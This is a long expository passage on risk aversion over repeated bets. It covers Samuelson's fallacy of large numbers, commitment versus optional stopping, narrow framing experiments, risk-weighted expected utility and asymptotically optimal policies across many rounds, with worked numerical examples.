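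Ross set a harder test, under which a person with a given utility function must accept every series of independent bets once it is long enough, provided the bets' means all stay above some positive amount. Exponential utility fails this test for any positive a, because some favorable bet is always too risky to accept. Hammarlid's definition applies to one utility function and one series at a time. Exponential utility with a = 0.004 meets it for Samuelson's bet, but only trivially, because a person with that utility would accept even the first bet.

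The question also matters when the alternative is another lottery. Hellwig (1995), in *The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles*, studied when a person will prefer a long enough series of one lottery to an equally long series of any other lottery with a lower mean. It is enough that the person's absolute risk aversion goes to zero as wealth becomes extremely high and as it becomes extremely low. With enough rounds, such a person would rather commit to the bold lottery every round than to the cautious one.

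### Wealth thresholds when risk aversion falls with wealth

Most utility functions that economists use do not satisfy Hellwig's condition. If absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, it cannot go to zero as wealth falls. For these functions, committing to more bets can require more wealth.

Take logarithmic utility again. The person should accept one bet when the product of the two possible wealth levels is greater than w²:

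(w + 200)(w − 100) > w²

This simplifies to 100w > 20,000, or w > 200.

If they must commit to two bets, the four equally likely results leave them with w + 400, w + 100, w + 100 and w − 200. They should accept when

(w + 400)(w + 100)²(w − 200) > w⁴.

Multiplying out and dividing by 400 gives w³ − 75w² − 35,000w − 2,000,000 > 0, which holds when wealth is above about 248. So a person with 220 should accept one bet but refuse a contract for two. To them, one bet is worth a sure gain of 4.5, while the contract for two is as bad as a sure loss of 31. This is mainly because two losses would leave them with only 20.

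For longer series, the decision depends on the largest possible loss, because having nothing left is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility. A person with 5,000 should commit to 49 bets, since losing all of them would still leave 100. They should refuse to commit to 50, even though the chance of losing all 50 is less than one in a thousand trillion. Committing to Samuelson's full hundred bets requires more than 10,000.

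Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, calculated the same kind of threshold for power utility, which has constant relative risk aversion γ and includes logarithmic utility as the case γ = 1. With γ = 2, the lowest whole-number wealth at which a person accepts Samuelson's bet is 401. It rises to 435 for two committed bets, 475 for three and 1,103 for eleven. A person who would accept a series of bets may still prefer a shorter one. With γ = 1.5 and a bet of +110 or −100, someone with wealth of 1,719 would accept twelve bets but would rather have six.

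Whelan also offers a general proof for small bets. It approximates the utility function near current wealth by a parabola, and finds that a person is indifferent to N bets, each with mean μ and variance σ², when their absolute risk aversion is

2μ / (σ² + Nμ²).

This falls as N rises. If risk aversion decreases with wealth, a lower limit on risk aversion means a higher threshold for wealth.

The approximation weakens this proof. For Samuelson's bet, the formula gives a limit of 0.0040 for one bet and 0.0036 for two. But for exponential utility the true limit is 0.00481 for any number of bets, so the decline comes from the approximation. Smaller bets don't solve the problem, because the effect of N then shrinks as fast as the terms the approximation omits. Whelan's exact calculations for power utility are better evidence.

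A theorem from *Standard Risk Aversion* supports part of the result without any approximation. Absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, describes how quickly the slope of the utility function flattens out. The theorem shows that if absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence both decrease with wealth, independent risks that are undesirable separately are also undesirable together. For power utility these measures are γ/w and (γ + 1)/w, so both decrease. Someone with this utility who refuses one bet must therefore refuse two. Since the pair is then an undesirable risk, they must also refuse three, and so on. This rules out the colleague's pair of choices for anyone with power utility, but it does not prove that the threshold rises with every extra bet.

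Whelan doubts that it made sense for the colleague to refuse the single bet. Someone with power utility and a wealth of 10,001 would refuse it only if γ were above 48, and would refuse the hundred bets only if γ were above 8.5. Even 8.5 is well above the usual empirical estimates. Whelan thinks the most likely explanation is loss aversion, giving losses more weight than gains. Researchers have since run experiments on how people judge such series of bets.

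### When later bets are optional

Samuelson assumed that accepting the series committed his colleague to playing all hundred bets. If a person may decline later bets, the threshold moves in the opposite direction.

Suppose someone with logarithmic utility can take a first bet and then decide whether to take a second. After a win they have more than 200, so they accept the second bet and finish with w + 400 or w + 100. After a loss they have w − 100. If they started with less than 300, this is below 200 and they stop. The four equally likely results therefore include w − 100 twice, and the first bet is worth taking when

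(w + 400)(w + 100)(w − 100)² > w⁴.

This simplifies to 3w³ − 500w² − 30,000w + 4,000,000 > 0. The person needs wealth of at least 100 to cover a loss, and in that range the inequality holds when w is about 181 or more.

A person with 190, for example, should refuse a single bet, which is as bad as a sure loss of 2.7. But if offered two optional bets, they should accept the first, because accepting it with the option of a second is as good as a sure gain of 2.9. This does not contradict Samuelson's theorem, since this person would accept a single bet after a win, when they have 390.

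The same calculation for up to four bets gives these thresholds:

| Number of bets | Least wealth to commit to all of them | Least wealth to take the first, if later ones are optional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 248 | 181 |
| 3 | 314 | 170 |
| 4 | 401 | 163 |

The running example shows a similar gap between committing in advance and being free to react. A person with logarithmic utility has a one-round border of 8. If they must fix both choices in advance, playing bold twice is best only above about 8.66. If they can choose again after seeing the first payoff, starting with bold is best above about 6.89.

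Gollier's result in *Repeated Optional Gambles and Risk Aversion* follows from a short argument when the future bets are identical. Suppose a person plans to refuse today's bet and take one later. If they instead take today's bet and skip the last one, their chance of reaching each final level of wealth is the same, because the bets are identical and independent. Waiting therefore has no advantage, and they should accept today if any plan for the series is better than keeping their current wealth. A plan for ten bets also works for eleven, because they can refuse the eleventh, so a longer series can only add to the wealth levels at which they should accept.

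This argument does not work if the later bets are different, since taking today's bet is then no substitute for taking tomorrow's. Someone with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 210 should accept Samuelson's bet if nothing follows it. But if tomorrow they can take an even chance of winning 600 or losing 100, they should refuse today's bet. If they accept it and lose, they will have 110, and they would have to turn down tomorrow's better bet because a second loss would leave them with 10. Accepting today's bet and then making the best choice tomorrow is as good as a sure wealth of 248, while refusing today's and taking tomorrow's is as good as a sure wealth of 298.

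Gollier applies the analysis to risky investment projects that an investor cannot divide and to the demand for insurance over time. Whelan points out that the colleague asked to make a hundred bets and appealed to the law of averages, which needs a long series to work. This counts against using the analysis to defend his choice by supposing that he secretly meant to stop after some early losses.

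### Quitting when behind

In *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers and optional stopping*, Peköz (2002) finds that, under some mild conditions, a person who has the option to quit should essentially always accept a long enough series of good bets. Quitting when behind works well, but quitting when ahead does not.

Quitting when ahead limits the possible gain but not the possible loss. With Samuelson's bet, a person who stops as soon as they are ahead can never win more than 200, but they can still lose 100 on every bet in the series. Peköz objects that however good the bets are, some chance of a very large final loss can remain, and some utility functions make that loss bad enough to outweigh all the other possible outcomes.

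Quitting when behind limits the loss instead. Someone who stops as soon as their wealth falls below its starting level loses exactly 100 on Samuelson's bet and can win up to 200 for every bet in the series. Let q be the chance that they ever fall behind if the series has no end. They fall behind immediately if they lose the first bet. If they win it, their total has to fall by 100 three times, which has a chance of q³. So

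q = ½ + ½q³,

and the solution below 1 is q = 0.618. In a very long series, then, they lose 100 about 62% of the time. The other 38% of the time they never fall behind, and their gains grow by an average of about 50 per bet.

For someone with logarithmic utility, this rule makes a long enough series acceptable at any wealth above 100, because losing 100 lowers their utility by a fixed amount while the utility of the gains has no upper limit. Power utility with γ = 2 does have an upper limit, so even with an endless series, the rule is better than refusing only when wealth is above about 262, still well below the 400 needed for a single bet.

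The difference between the two rules is already large with two bets. If a person with logarithmic utility stops after a win but plays again after a loss, they need

(w + 200)²(w + 100)(w − 200) > w⁴,

which requires a wealth of about 260. That is more than the 248 they need to commit to both bets, and much more than the 181 they need when they stop after a loss and continue after a win. Quitting when ahead makes them give up the second bet when they can best afford it and take it when they can least afford it.

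Being able to quit when behind does not make the first bet worth taking for everyone. A person with exponential utility and a risk-aversion coefficient a above 0.00481 refuses the bet at every wealth, so by Samuelson's induction they should refuse the first bet whatever stopping rule they plan to use.

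## Judging lotteries one at a time or as a series

Samuelson's colleague refused a single bet but accepted a hundred of them together. Economists use "narrow framing" or "narrow bracketing" to mean judging each lottery alone, and "broad framing" to mean combining the lotteries and judging the distribution of the total.

The myopic person described earlier still counts the money already won. A narrow framer ignores even that and measures each payoff from the same starting point. Ignoring past winnings doesn't change the choices of someone with exponential utility. For most other people, the two framings can lead to different choices, and the narrow framer's choice can be one that anybody would consider worse.

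### A pair of choices that wastes money

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to make two decisions at the same time, which Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, reproduce:

- **First decision:** (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 75% chance of gaining nothing.
- **Second decision:** (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and a 25% chance of losing nothing.

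When people made the two choices separately, 73% chose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combinations as a single choice, everyone took the better one. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 150 people answered the separate version and 86 answered the combined one.

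Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, predicts the mistake. Under this theory, people tend to avoid risk when they face gains and seek it when they face losses. Someone who applies these attitudes to each decision separately gives up $10 on average to avoid the risk in B, then takes on a similar risk in D without improving the average outcome.

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that the problem is much more general and can arise whenever a person's risk premium for some lottery changes after a fixed sum is added to all its payoffs. For example, suppose a narrow framer values every payoff x by ln(10 + x), as if their wealth were always 10. They value the bold lottery at 0.583, so they prefer a sure 0.59. If both payoffs rise by 10, the lottery pays 14 or 8 and they value it at 10.785, so they choose it over a sure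 10.78. Together, these two choices pay 14.59 or 8.59. The opposite choices would pay 14.78 or 8.78 with the same odds.

Among people who maximize expected utility, only those with linear or exponential utility can judge lotteries one at a time without risking a dominated result, meaning one that another available combination beats at every payoff level. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that, for everyone else, partly considering the total doesn't remove this risk. If they give even a tiny weight to judging payoffs separately, some pair of decisions will lead them to a dominated result. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) studies which preferences always give the same choices whether lotteries are judged separately or together, and finds that the answer depends on how rich the sets of options are.

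These examples combine two different decisions, but repeating the same decision can also lead to a dominated result. Suppose one lottery pays 0 or 2 with equal chances, while another pays 0 with a 20% chance, 1 with a 40% chance and 3 with a 40% chance. A narrow framer who cares mostly about getting at least 2 each time prefers the first lottery, which pays that much 50% of the time, against 40% for the second. But over two rounds, the second lottery is more likely to reach any given total above 0. It reaches 2 or more 80% of the time, against 75% for the first, and 4 or more 48% of the time, against 25%.

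### Experiments on framing

Rabin and Weizsäcker tested Tversky and Kahneman's pair on 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. In the small-stakes versions, they replaced the dollar amounts with pounds and divided them by 100. Some participants really won or lost these sums, and others received only a fixed fee.

| Version | Participants | Chose the dominated pair |
|---|---|---|
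| Two decisions, small real stakes | 53 | 28% |
| Two decisions, small hypothetical stakes | 44 | 34% |
| Two decisions, large hypothetical stakes | 48 | 54% |
| One combined decision, small real stakes | 45 | 0% |

The 28% is well below the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman found with small real stakes, but combining the decisions clearly had an effect. In a hypothetical version that Rabin and Weizsäcker ran in a representative survey of the US population, 66% chose the dominated pair when the decisions were separate and 6% when they were combined. In another of their examples, combining the decisions reduced dominated choices only from 50% to 29%, and they have no good explanation for the remaining errors.

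They estimate that people made 89% of the decisions with narrow framing. This figure is less secure than the raw results because they assume that everyone has the same utility function. Ellis and Freeman designed experiments that avoid this assumption. Participants divided budgets among assets, between people or among fictitious goods, and sometimes faced the same budget as part of a larger decision. By checking whether each person's choices were consistent, they could reject narrow framing as well as broad framing. Narrow framing best described 73% of participants, broad framing 14% and a mixture of the two 5%.

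Other experiments concern risks that people take repeatedly or hold together. According to Rabin and Weizsäcker, Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) showed that people's willingness to invest in a risky asset can depend on whether they see it alone or as part of a portfolio. Ellis and Freeman report that Gneezy and Potters (1997) found that people invested less in a risky asset when they chose and saw returns every period than when they had to choose for three periods in advance. Benartzi and Thaler (1999) found that many people who declined a repeated gamble accepted it once they saw the distribution of its total payoff. They also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns.

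Showing people the distribution of total outcomes does not always improve their choices. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) asked 2,640 people to choose which of two customers should receive a promotion. The promotion made that customer more likely to buy, and the participant's payoff depended on how many of the two customers bought. Half the participants also saw the chances of making zero, one or two sales. This information changed their choices considerably but did not raise the expected value of those choices. When both options had the same expected value, both groups tended to choose the one with lower variance, but the tendency was about half as strong among those who saw the distribution.

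Choosing a lower expected value is not necessarily a mistake for someone who dislikes risk, so this result is weaker evidence against broad framing than the dominated choices are against narrow framing. It does suggest that people who see the distribution may judge it differently. People may also frame some risks together and others separately. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) models a person who sorts sources of income into groups, judges the risks within each group together and then combines the results. It shows that merging groups makes dominated choices easier to avoid.

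### Rabin's calibration argument

Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that for people who maximize the expected utility of wealth, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. For instance, someone who would refuse a 50-50 bet to win $11 or lose $10 at every level of wealth must also refuse any 50-50 bet that risks losing $100, however much they could win.

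Suppose a risk-averse person, whatever their wealth, would refuse Samuelson's bet, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Divide wealth into steps of $100, and let the step just below their current wealth be worth 1 unit of utility.

- Because they refuse the bet now, the next two steps up are worth at most 1 together. Utility is concave, so the second of these is worth at most ½.
- They would also refuse the bet if they had $200 more, so the following two steps are worth at most ½ together. The two after that are worth at most ¼, and so on. All possible gains are therefore worth at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.
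- They would refuse it if they had $100 less, so the second step down is worth at least as much as the two steps above it, which is more than 1. A loss of $200 therefore costs more than 2.

This person must refuse an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $200.

The argument holds only if the person would refuse the small bet at their current wealth and every higher wealth, and if utility is a fixed function of wealth. A narrow framer can avoid the conclusion by measuring each bet from their current wealth. If they multiply losses by 2.5, as in the earlier example, they refuse Samuelson's bet at any wealth but accept an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $200. This describes many people's choices better, but people who choose this way can end up with dominated combinations of bets.

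Giving up expected utility does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to many other theories.

### Risk aversion without a curved utility function

In expected utility theory, a person can be risk-averse only because extra money matters less to them as they get richer. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may also care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents this attitude with a function r that adjusts probabilities. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the value of a lottery is

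u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where pⱼ is the chance of getting at least xⱼ. The person starts with the worst outcome, which they are sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, so that r(p) is below p, unlikely improvements count for less and the person is risk-averse even when utility is linear in money. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes the same idea in terms of outcomes, each of which has a weight that depends on its own probability and on the probability of something strictly better.

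Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². If utility equals money, a lottery is then worth the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. For Samuelson's bet, the worse of two draws is a win a quarter of the time, so the bet is worth ¼ × 200 − ¾ × 100 = −25, and the person refuses it.

The worse of two draws is their average minus half the gap between them. Over n bets, the average total grows in proportion to n, but the typical gap between two possible totals grows only in proportion to √n. To this person, two bets are worth −12.50, three are worth 9.38 and a hundred are worth about 4,155. The person can therefore, at every level of wealth, refuse one bet and accept a hundred, as Samuelson's colleague did.

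The example lotteries show the same reversal. For one round, the bold lottery is worth −0.5 and the cautious one 0.25. Over eight rounds, committing to the bold lottery is worth 3.29 and committing to the cautious one 3.21, and the difference keeps growing with more rounds.

### Thoma's argument from a lifetime of choices

This looks like a success for Buchak's theory, but Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, turns it into an objection. People rarely face a single risky choice. They decide again and again how to travel, where to eat and how to invest, and the argument is that someone who considers all these choices together should hardly be risk-averse about any small one. It has three main premises:

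- **Long series are nearly risk-neutral.** Under Buchak's theory, the value per bet of a long series approaches the bet's expected utility.
- **People should be resolute.** They should choose the best plan at the start and carry it out, even if they would later prefer to do something else.
- **Small decisions should match the full picture.** A person may consider one choice alone only if they have good reason to think they would choose the same way when considering their whole life.

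If all three are true, people who follow Buchak's theory should treat small risks almost as if they maximized expected utility. Thoma concludes that the theory cannot justify the everyday caution that made it attractive. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) had already found a similar tension in *Risk writ large*. Buchak's model is risk-seeking on one natural way of placing the Allais gambles, a well-known challenge to expected utility, in the context of a whole life.

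The argument relies heavily on the second premise. Suppose Samuelson's colleague has r(p) = p² and has planned to accept a hundred bets, one a day. On the last day he faces a bet that is worth −25 to him, whatever has already happened. If he is resolute, he accepts it anyway. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best on the last day, a problem known as time inconsistency. It does not arise under expected utility theory, where the best plan at the start remains the best later.

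The main alternative is sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts what they will want later and chooses the best current option given that prediction. Working back from the hundredth bet, the colleague refuses every one. He ends up with nothing, although at the start he would have paid up to $4,155 to bind himself to accept all of them. (Thoma puts this amount at $4,004.56, but the difference does not affect the argument.)

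Thoma replies that real life has no known last choice to reason backwards from. If there is always a good chance of many more bets, a sophisticated person can be right to accept today's bet, provided they expect to accept the later ones. If they expect to refuse all the later ones, they should judge today's bet on its own and refuse it too. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a sophisticated person with an open-ended future may accept every bet but does not have to.

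A defender of Buchak could reject the third premise and let people decide how many choices to consider together. Thoma objects that the theory would then give little guidance. Someone whose attitude to risk stays the same would refuse Samuelson's bets when considering them two at a time and accept them when considering them three at a time. Thoma also argues that r could no longer represent a steady trait such as prudence. This objection seems strong if the person can change the grouping freely, and weaker if something in the situation, such as an annual budget, fixes the grouping.

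### Wilkinson's exceptions

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that many repetitions often lead a risk-averse person to choose by expected value, but argues that the exceptions are too important to ignore. One exception is a choice between lotteries with the same mean. Someone with r(p) = p² prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 2 or 0, and still does however many times the choice is repeated, because the penalty for risk never falls to zero.

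Another exception arises because lives are finite. Wilkinson compares a donation that certainly cures one person of blindness with one that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people, or 1.01 people on average. Wilkinson says that with r(p) = p², 11 repetitions are enough to make the risky donation better. In fact, 11 risky donations are worth about 1.1 cures, while 11 safe ones are worth 11, and the risky donation becomes better only after about 321,000 repetitions. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's point, since nobody donates that often.

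Wilkinson also replies that people with sufficiently extreme risk attitudes can remain cautious over longer series, and that such attitudes are not really extreme when applied to a whole life. But they do seem extreme for bets as favorable as Samuelson's. With linear utility and r(p) = pᵏ, a person needs k above 1,000 to refuse a series of a hundred such bets. That person would also refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of winning a million dollars and a 1% chance of losing $100.

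The strongest exception is a bet with large stakes. Samuelson's bet is worth −25 alone, but it adds about 46 for someone who already holds 99 others. A bet with stakes a hundred times larger, to win $20,000 or lose $10,000, is worth −2,500 alone and still lowers the total value by about 2,080 when added to a hundred small bets. The combined outcome of the small bets varies too little to make the large bet's risk unimportant. Wilkinson's examples of such choices include choosing a career and deciding whether to start a war.

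Thoma's and Wilkinson's positions are more compatible than they first appear, because Thoma's conclusion is mostly about small stakes. A lifetime of choices undermines the justification for refusing ordinary small bets, but leaves room for caution about rare and very large ones. They disagree about whether that room for caution is enough to make Buchak's theory a real alternative. Wilkinson's answer seems better, because a theory that differs only on the most serious decisions still matters a great deal.

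A sophisticated chooser may also take more risks than the example of the hundred refused bets suggests. Wilkinson points out that if the safer option is itself somewhat risky, the uncertainty from later rounds makes early risks more acceptable. A sophisticated person with r(p) = p² chooses the bold lottery in every round until the last 85, then chooses the cautious one. A resolute person would do better by choosing the bold lottery throughout with as few as eight rounds. Wilkinson compares the sophisticated person's late caution to the common advice to hold safer investments when approaching retirement.

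Wilkinson extends the discussion to expected utility, but one of the theorems there is too strong. It states that whenever absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth, enough repetitions will make the person prefer the lottery with the higher mean. A counterexample is

u(w) = −exp(−0.01w) − exp(−0.02w).

This person's risk aversion falls from about 0.02 towards 0.01 as wealth rises, but it stays above 0.00481, so by Samuelson's theorem they refuse his bets however many are offered. The proof shows that enough bets make the chance of a bad average as small as desired. But the worst total loss grows with the number of bets, and its disutility can grow faster than its probability falls. Hammarlid's and Hellwig's conditions are safer because they limit how steeply utility can fall.

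### Stefánsson on Samuelson's premises

In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson argues that it would beg the question to avoid this dispute by using Samuelson's theorem to show that the colleague's preferences are irrational. He rebuilds the argument from three assumptions: the person refuses the bet at every relevant wealth, their preferences are transitive, and they satisfy a principle called event-wise dominance.

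Under event-wise dominance, someone who can divide the possibilities into events, and who prefers the same option whichever event occurs, should prefer that option overall. In Samuelson's case, the events are the possible results of the first 99 bets. The person would refuse the hundredth bet after any of these results, so the principle requires them to prefer 99 bets to 100.

Buchak's theory violates this principle. With r(p) = p², a person who has seen the first bet's result would refuse a second, whether they won or lost. Before seeing that result, though, they prefer two bets to one, because they value two at −12.50 and one at −25. Stefánsson argues that this can be reasonable because the first bet's result does not determine what the second pays. If the second bet wins, the person is better off for having taken it, and that possible outcome gives them a reason to want it.

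Under a weaker principle, state-wise dominance, one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well however all the coins land, and better in some cases. This principle is much harder to reject, but it does not support Samuelson's conclusion, because a hundred bets pay more than 99 whenever the last one wins.

Stefánsson also shows that event-wise dominance is very close to the sure-thing principle. Critics of expected utility already reject that principle, so they have no reason to accept Samuelson's argument as a general case against risk aversion. This does not answer Thoma, who starts from Buchak's own theory. Stefánsson acknowledges that a full defense of the colleague would also have to explain why he may look at one bet at a time when he expects many more.

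### Defining risk aversion by repetition

*A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Aumann, 2016) makes repetition part of the definition of risk aversion. The usual definition compares a lottery with its mean, which requires a numerical scale. Money provides one, but temperature, pain and health have no obvious equivalent. Aumann wanted a definition that uses only the person's own preferences.

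In each round, the person can take a lottery or its certainty equivalent, and always takes the certainty equivalent. On this definition, they are risk-averse if, with probability 1, this leaves them worse off from some round onwards than taking the lotteries would have, by their own ranking of sure outcomes. The lotteries must stay within bounds and not shrink to nothing, since otherwise a few of them could determine the whole comparison.

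Someone with exponential utility and a = 0.1 is indifferent between the bold lottery and a sure 0.557. Over a hundred rounds, always taking the sure amount yields about 56, while the lotteries pay 100 on average. The chance that the lotteries pay less than the sure amounts is about 7% after a hundred rounds and below two in a million after a thousand. The law of large numbers implies that the lotteries' total eventually exceeds the sure total and stays above it.

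Aumann relates this definition to the standard one, in which utility is concave, by measuring concavity on a scale built from the person's preferences among sure outcomes. Concavity is not quite enough to satisfy Aumann's definition, because risk aversion must also not fade too quickly as wealth grows. With logarithmic utility, it fades too quickly. The certainty equivalent of the bold lottery gets closer to its mean as wealth grows, so after n rounds, a person who always takes the certainty equivalent is behind the lotteries' expected total by an amount that grows only like log n. Random variation in the lotteries' total grows like √n, so that total keeps falling below the sure amount from time to time, however long the sequence lasts.

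An almost sure cost in the long run also does not prove that the sure amounts were a bad choice. The definition does not specify how long the person must wait, and someone with a fixed horizon may reasonably care about the unlikely cases where the lotteries do badly.

### What to know before combining future choices

Broad framing is practical only if a person knows something about the choices still to come, though they don't need an exact count. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, someone offered Samuelson's bets as a package needs to know only whether there will be at least three. For the example lotteries, they need to know whether there will be at least eight rounds and whether they will keep to the plan. If they expect to become cautious near the end, the minimum number of rounds is much higher.

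Someone deciding whether to accept a lottery needs to know what the later lotteries are and how large their stakes are compared with today's. Many small future bets make one more small bet safer but barely reduce the risk of a very large one. The possible losses matter too, because someone who runs out of money partway through can't play the later rounds that were supposed to balance out the early ones.

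Independence is the most important thing to check. A hundred of Samuelson's bets on separate coins are worth about 4,155 to the person with r(p) = p². If the same coin toss decides all hundred, they amount to a single bet that wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, which is worth −2,500 to that person. Someone who buys shares in a hundred companies, or makes the same kind of investment every year, may be somewhere between these two cases, and should find out what could make all the investments fail together before relying on gains and losses to average out.

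## Many rounds: staying with one lottery or switching

Over hundreds of rounds, a nearly best policy may be much easier to find and follow than the best one. Chen and colleagues (*Economic Theory*, 2025) study asymptotically optimal policies, which are as good as any other as the number of rounds grows without limit. They find that a person can stay with one lottery if their attitude to risk never changes, but may have to switch if it depends on past results.

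### A utility function of two averages

Instead of applying utility to final wealth, Chen and colleagues apply it to two summaries of the payoffs. Let Zᵢ be the payoff in round i and mᵢ the mean of the lottery the person chose for that round. Then

x = (Z₁ + … + Zₙ) / n

y = [(Z₁ − m₁) + … + (Zₙ − mₙ)] / √n

and the value of a policy is the expected value of u(x, y). So x is the average payoff, while y measures how far the payoffs have run ahead of, or behind, what the chosen lotteries pay on average. For example, someone who wins 4 and loses 2 on the bold lottery and then gets 1 from the cautious one has an average payoff of 1. The three deviations are 3, −3 and 0.5, so y is 0.5/√3, or about 0.29. Because a policy can react to earlier payoffs, mᵢ is a conditional mean, which the person knows only once round i arrives.

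The two sums need different divisors because they grow at different speeds. As with Samuelson's bets, the standard deviation of an average shrinks towards zero as rounds are added, so if y were also divided by n, risk would disappear from the criterion. Dividing by √n keeps the standard deviation of y at 3 for the bold lottery at every horizon, so both the mean and the risk still matter in the limit. Chen, Epstein and Zhang (2021) likewise point out in *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* that, for loss-averse people choosing among lotteries with equal means, dividing by n would make every single-lottery policy equally good in the limit, however risky.

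With this scaling, the same cumulative shortfall counts for less when the horizon is longer. A shortfall of 30 gives y = −3 over 100 rounds but only −1 over 900. The results therefore don't carry over to someone with a fixed exponential utility function for the total, for whom a rare but very large loss can outweigh everything else. The scaling doesn't change the ranking of policies if the person penalizes the variance or semivariance of the deviations, because multiplying the whole criterion by n then gives the expected total minus a penalty on the unscaled sum of deviations.

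Chen and colleagues admit that their form of utility is "ad hoc in the sense of (currently) lacking axiomatic foundations". Nobody has derived it from conditions on preferences, the way Wakker derived expected utility with linear and exponential functions. They defend it as plausible and productive, and say they know of no axiomatic model for payoff streams of any finite length that yields interesting results for this problem. One special case has axioms, but there only the means matter in the long run. The usual model in economics adds up a separate utility for each round, which treats a dollar in one round as an imperfect substitute for a dollar in another.

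Another reason for caution is that y depends on which lotteries produced the total as well as on the total itself. Chen and colleagues say that the total, such as the number of clicks or dollars, is what matters in their applications. Suppose one person plays the bold lottery three times and gets 4, −2 and −2, while another plays the cautious one three times and gets 0 each time. Both end with 0, but the first person's deviations add up to −3 and the second person's to −1.5. A criterion that penalizes negative deviations therefore ranks the second result higher, although someone who cares only about final wealth would be indifferent.

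### Means, variances and redundant lotteries

Let Vₙ be the highest value that any policy can reach over n rounds. Theorem 1 has three parts:

1. Vₙ approaches a limit, V, as n grows.
2. V depends on the lotteries only through their means and variances.
3. V depends only on the extreme mean-variance pairs, and the person can ignore the other lotteries.

The theorem requires u to be continuous and to grow no faster than some power of x and y. The payoffs must also not have too heavy a tail, a condition that every lottery with finitely many payoffs meets. The theorem doesn't require the person to be risk-averse or even to prefer more money to less.

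The second part resembles the ordinary central limit theorem, under which the scaled sum of many independent draws from one lottery approaches a normal distribution, whatever the lottery's shape. That theorem does not cover a person who switches lotteries in response to earlier payoffs, because the variance of each round then depends on earlier results. Chen and colleagues prove a new version in which the mean and variance can change from round to round, as long as they stay within a fixed set. They build on work by the mathematician Shige Peng, who used such sets to represent doubt about the true odds, but here the odds are known and the set represents the person's options.

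The "extreme" lotteries in the third part are the ones at the corners of a rubber band stretched around all the lotteries, when each is plotted as a point with its mean on one axis and its variance on the other. The bold lottery is at (1, 9) and the cautious one is at (0.5, 0.25). A third lottery that pays 7.20 one time in ten and 0.03 otherwise has a mean of about 0.75 and a variance of about 4.625. This puts it halfway between the other two, so adding it doesn't raise V.

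A person can replace this lottery by playing bold and cautious equally often, which gives an average mean of 0.75 and an average variance of 4.625. (Choosing between them by coin toss gives a total variance of 4.69 per round, but the extra 0.06 comes from the difference in their means, which y leaves out.) Holding half a unit of each lottery together gives the same mean but a variance of only 2.31. If someone offered that combination as a single lottery, it would be extreme and could be well worth having.

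The third lottery is redundant only in the limit of many rounds. Suppose a person values a lottery at its mean minus 0.1 times its semivariance below the mean. For a single round, the third lottery is worth 0.704, the bold lottery 0.55 and the cautious one 0.4875, so this person should choose the third. Its penalty is small because most of its variance comes from its rare large win, which the semivariance does not count. Theorem 1 does not establish how many rounds are needed for the limit to be a good guide.

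### The limit equation

V comes from backward induction. Let v(t, x, y) be the best value the person can still reach after a fraction t of the rounds, when the first running sum divided by n is x and the second divided by √n is y. One more round adds 1/n to t, Z/n to x and (Z − m)/√n to y.

If the person chooses lottery k, with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², the expected change in v is approximately

(1/n) × [vₜ + μₖvₓ + ½σₖ²vᵧᵧ],

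where subscripts on v mean derivatives. The first derivative in y drops out because deviations from the mean average zero. The second derivative in x drops out because the change in x is of size 1/n, so its square is far too small to matter. The change in y is of size 1/√n, so its square is as large as the change in x, and the variance stays in the formula.

The best value already assumes the best choice, so its expected change must be zero when the person chooses well and no higher when they choose badly. In the limit, this gives

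vₜ + maxₖ[μₖvₓ + ½σₖ²vᵧᵧ] = 0, with v(1, x, y) = u(x, y).

The value of the whole problem is V = v(0, 0, 0). Solving for v is backward induction with infinitely many tiny steps. Because v may have kinks, Chen and colleagues use viscosity solutions, which define what it means to solve a differential equation even where a derivative does not exist.

The equation also suggests a rule for choosing. If v rises with x, let

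r = −½vᵧᵧ/vₓ.

In each round, the person should choose the lottery with the highest mean minus r times its variance, where r can change with the running deviation and the time left. For the example lotteries, bold is at least as good when 1 − 9r is at least 0.5 − 0.25r, or when r is at most 0.5/8.75 = 0.057.

This also explains the third part of Theorem 1. For any given r, the quantity to maximize is a linear function of the mean and variance, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner, although other points along an edge may tie with it.

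### When the person should stay with one lottery

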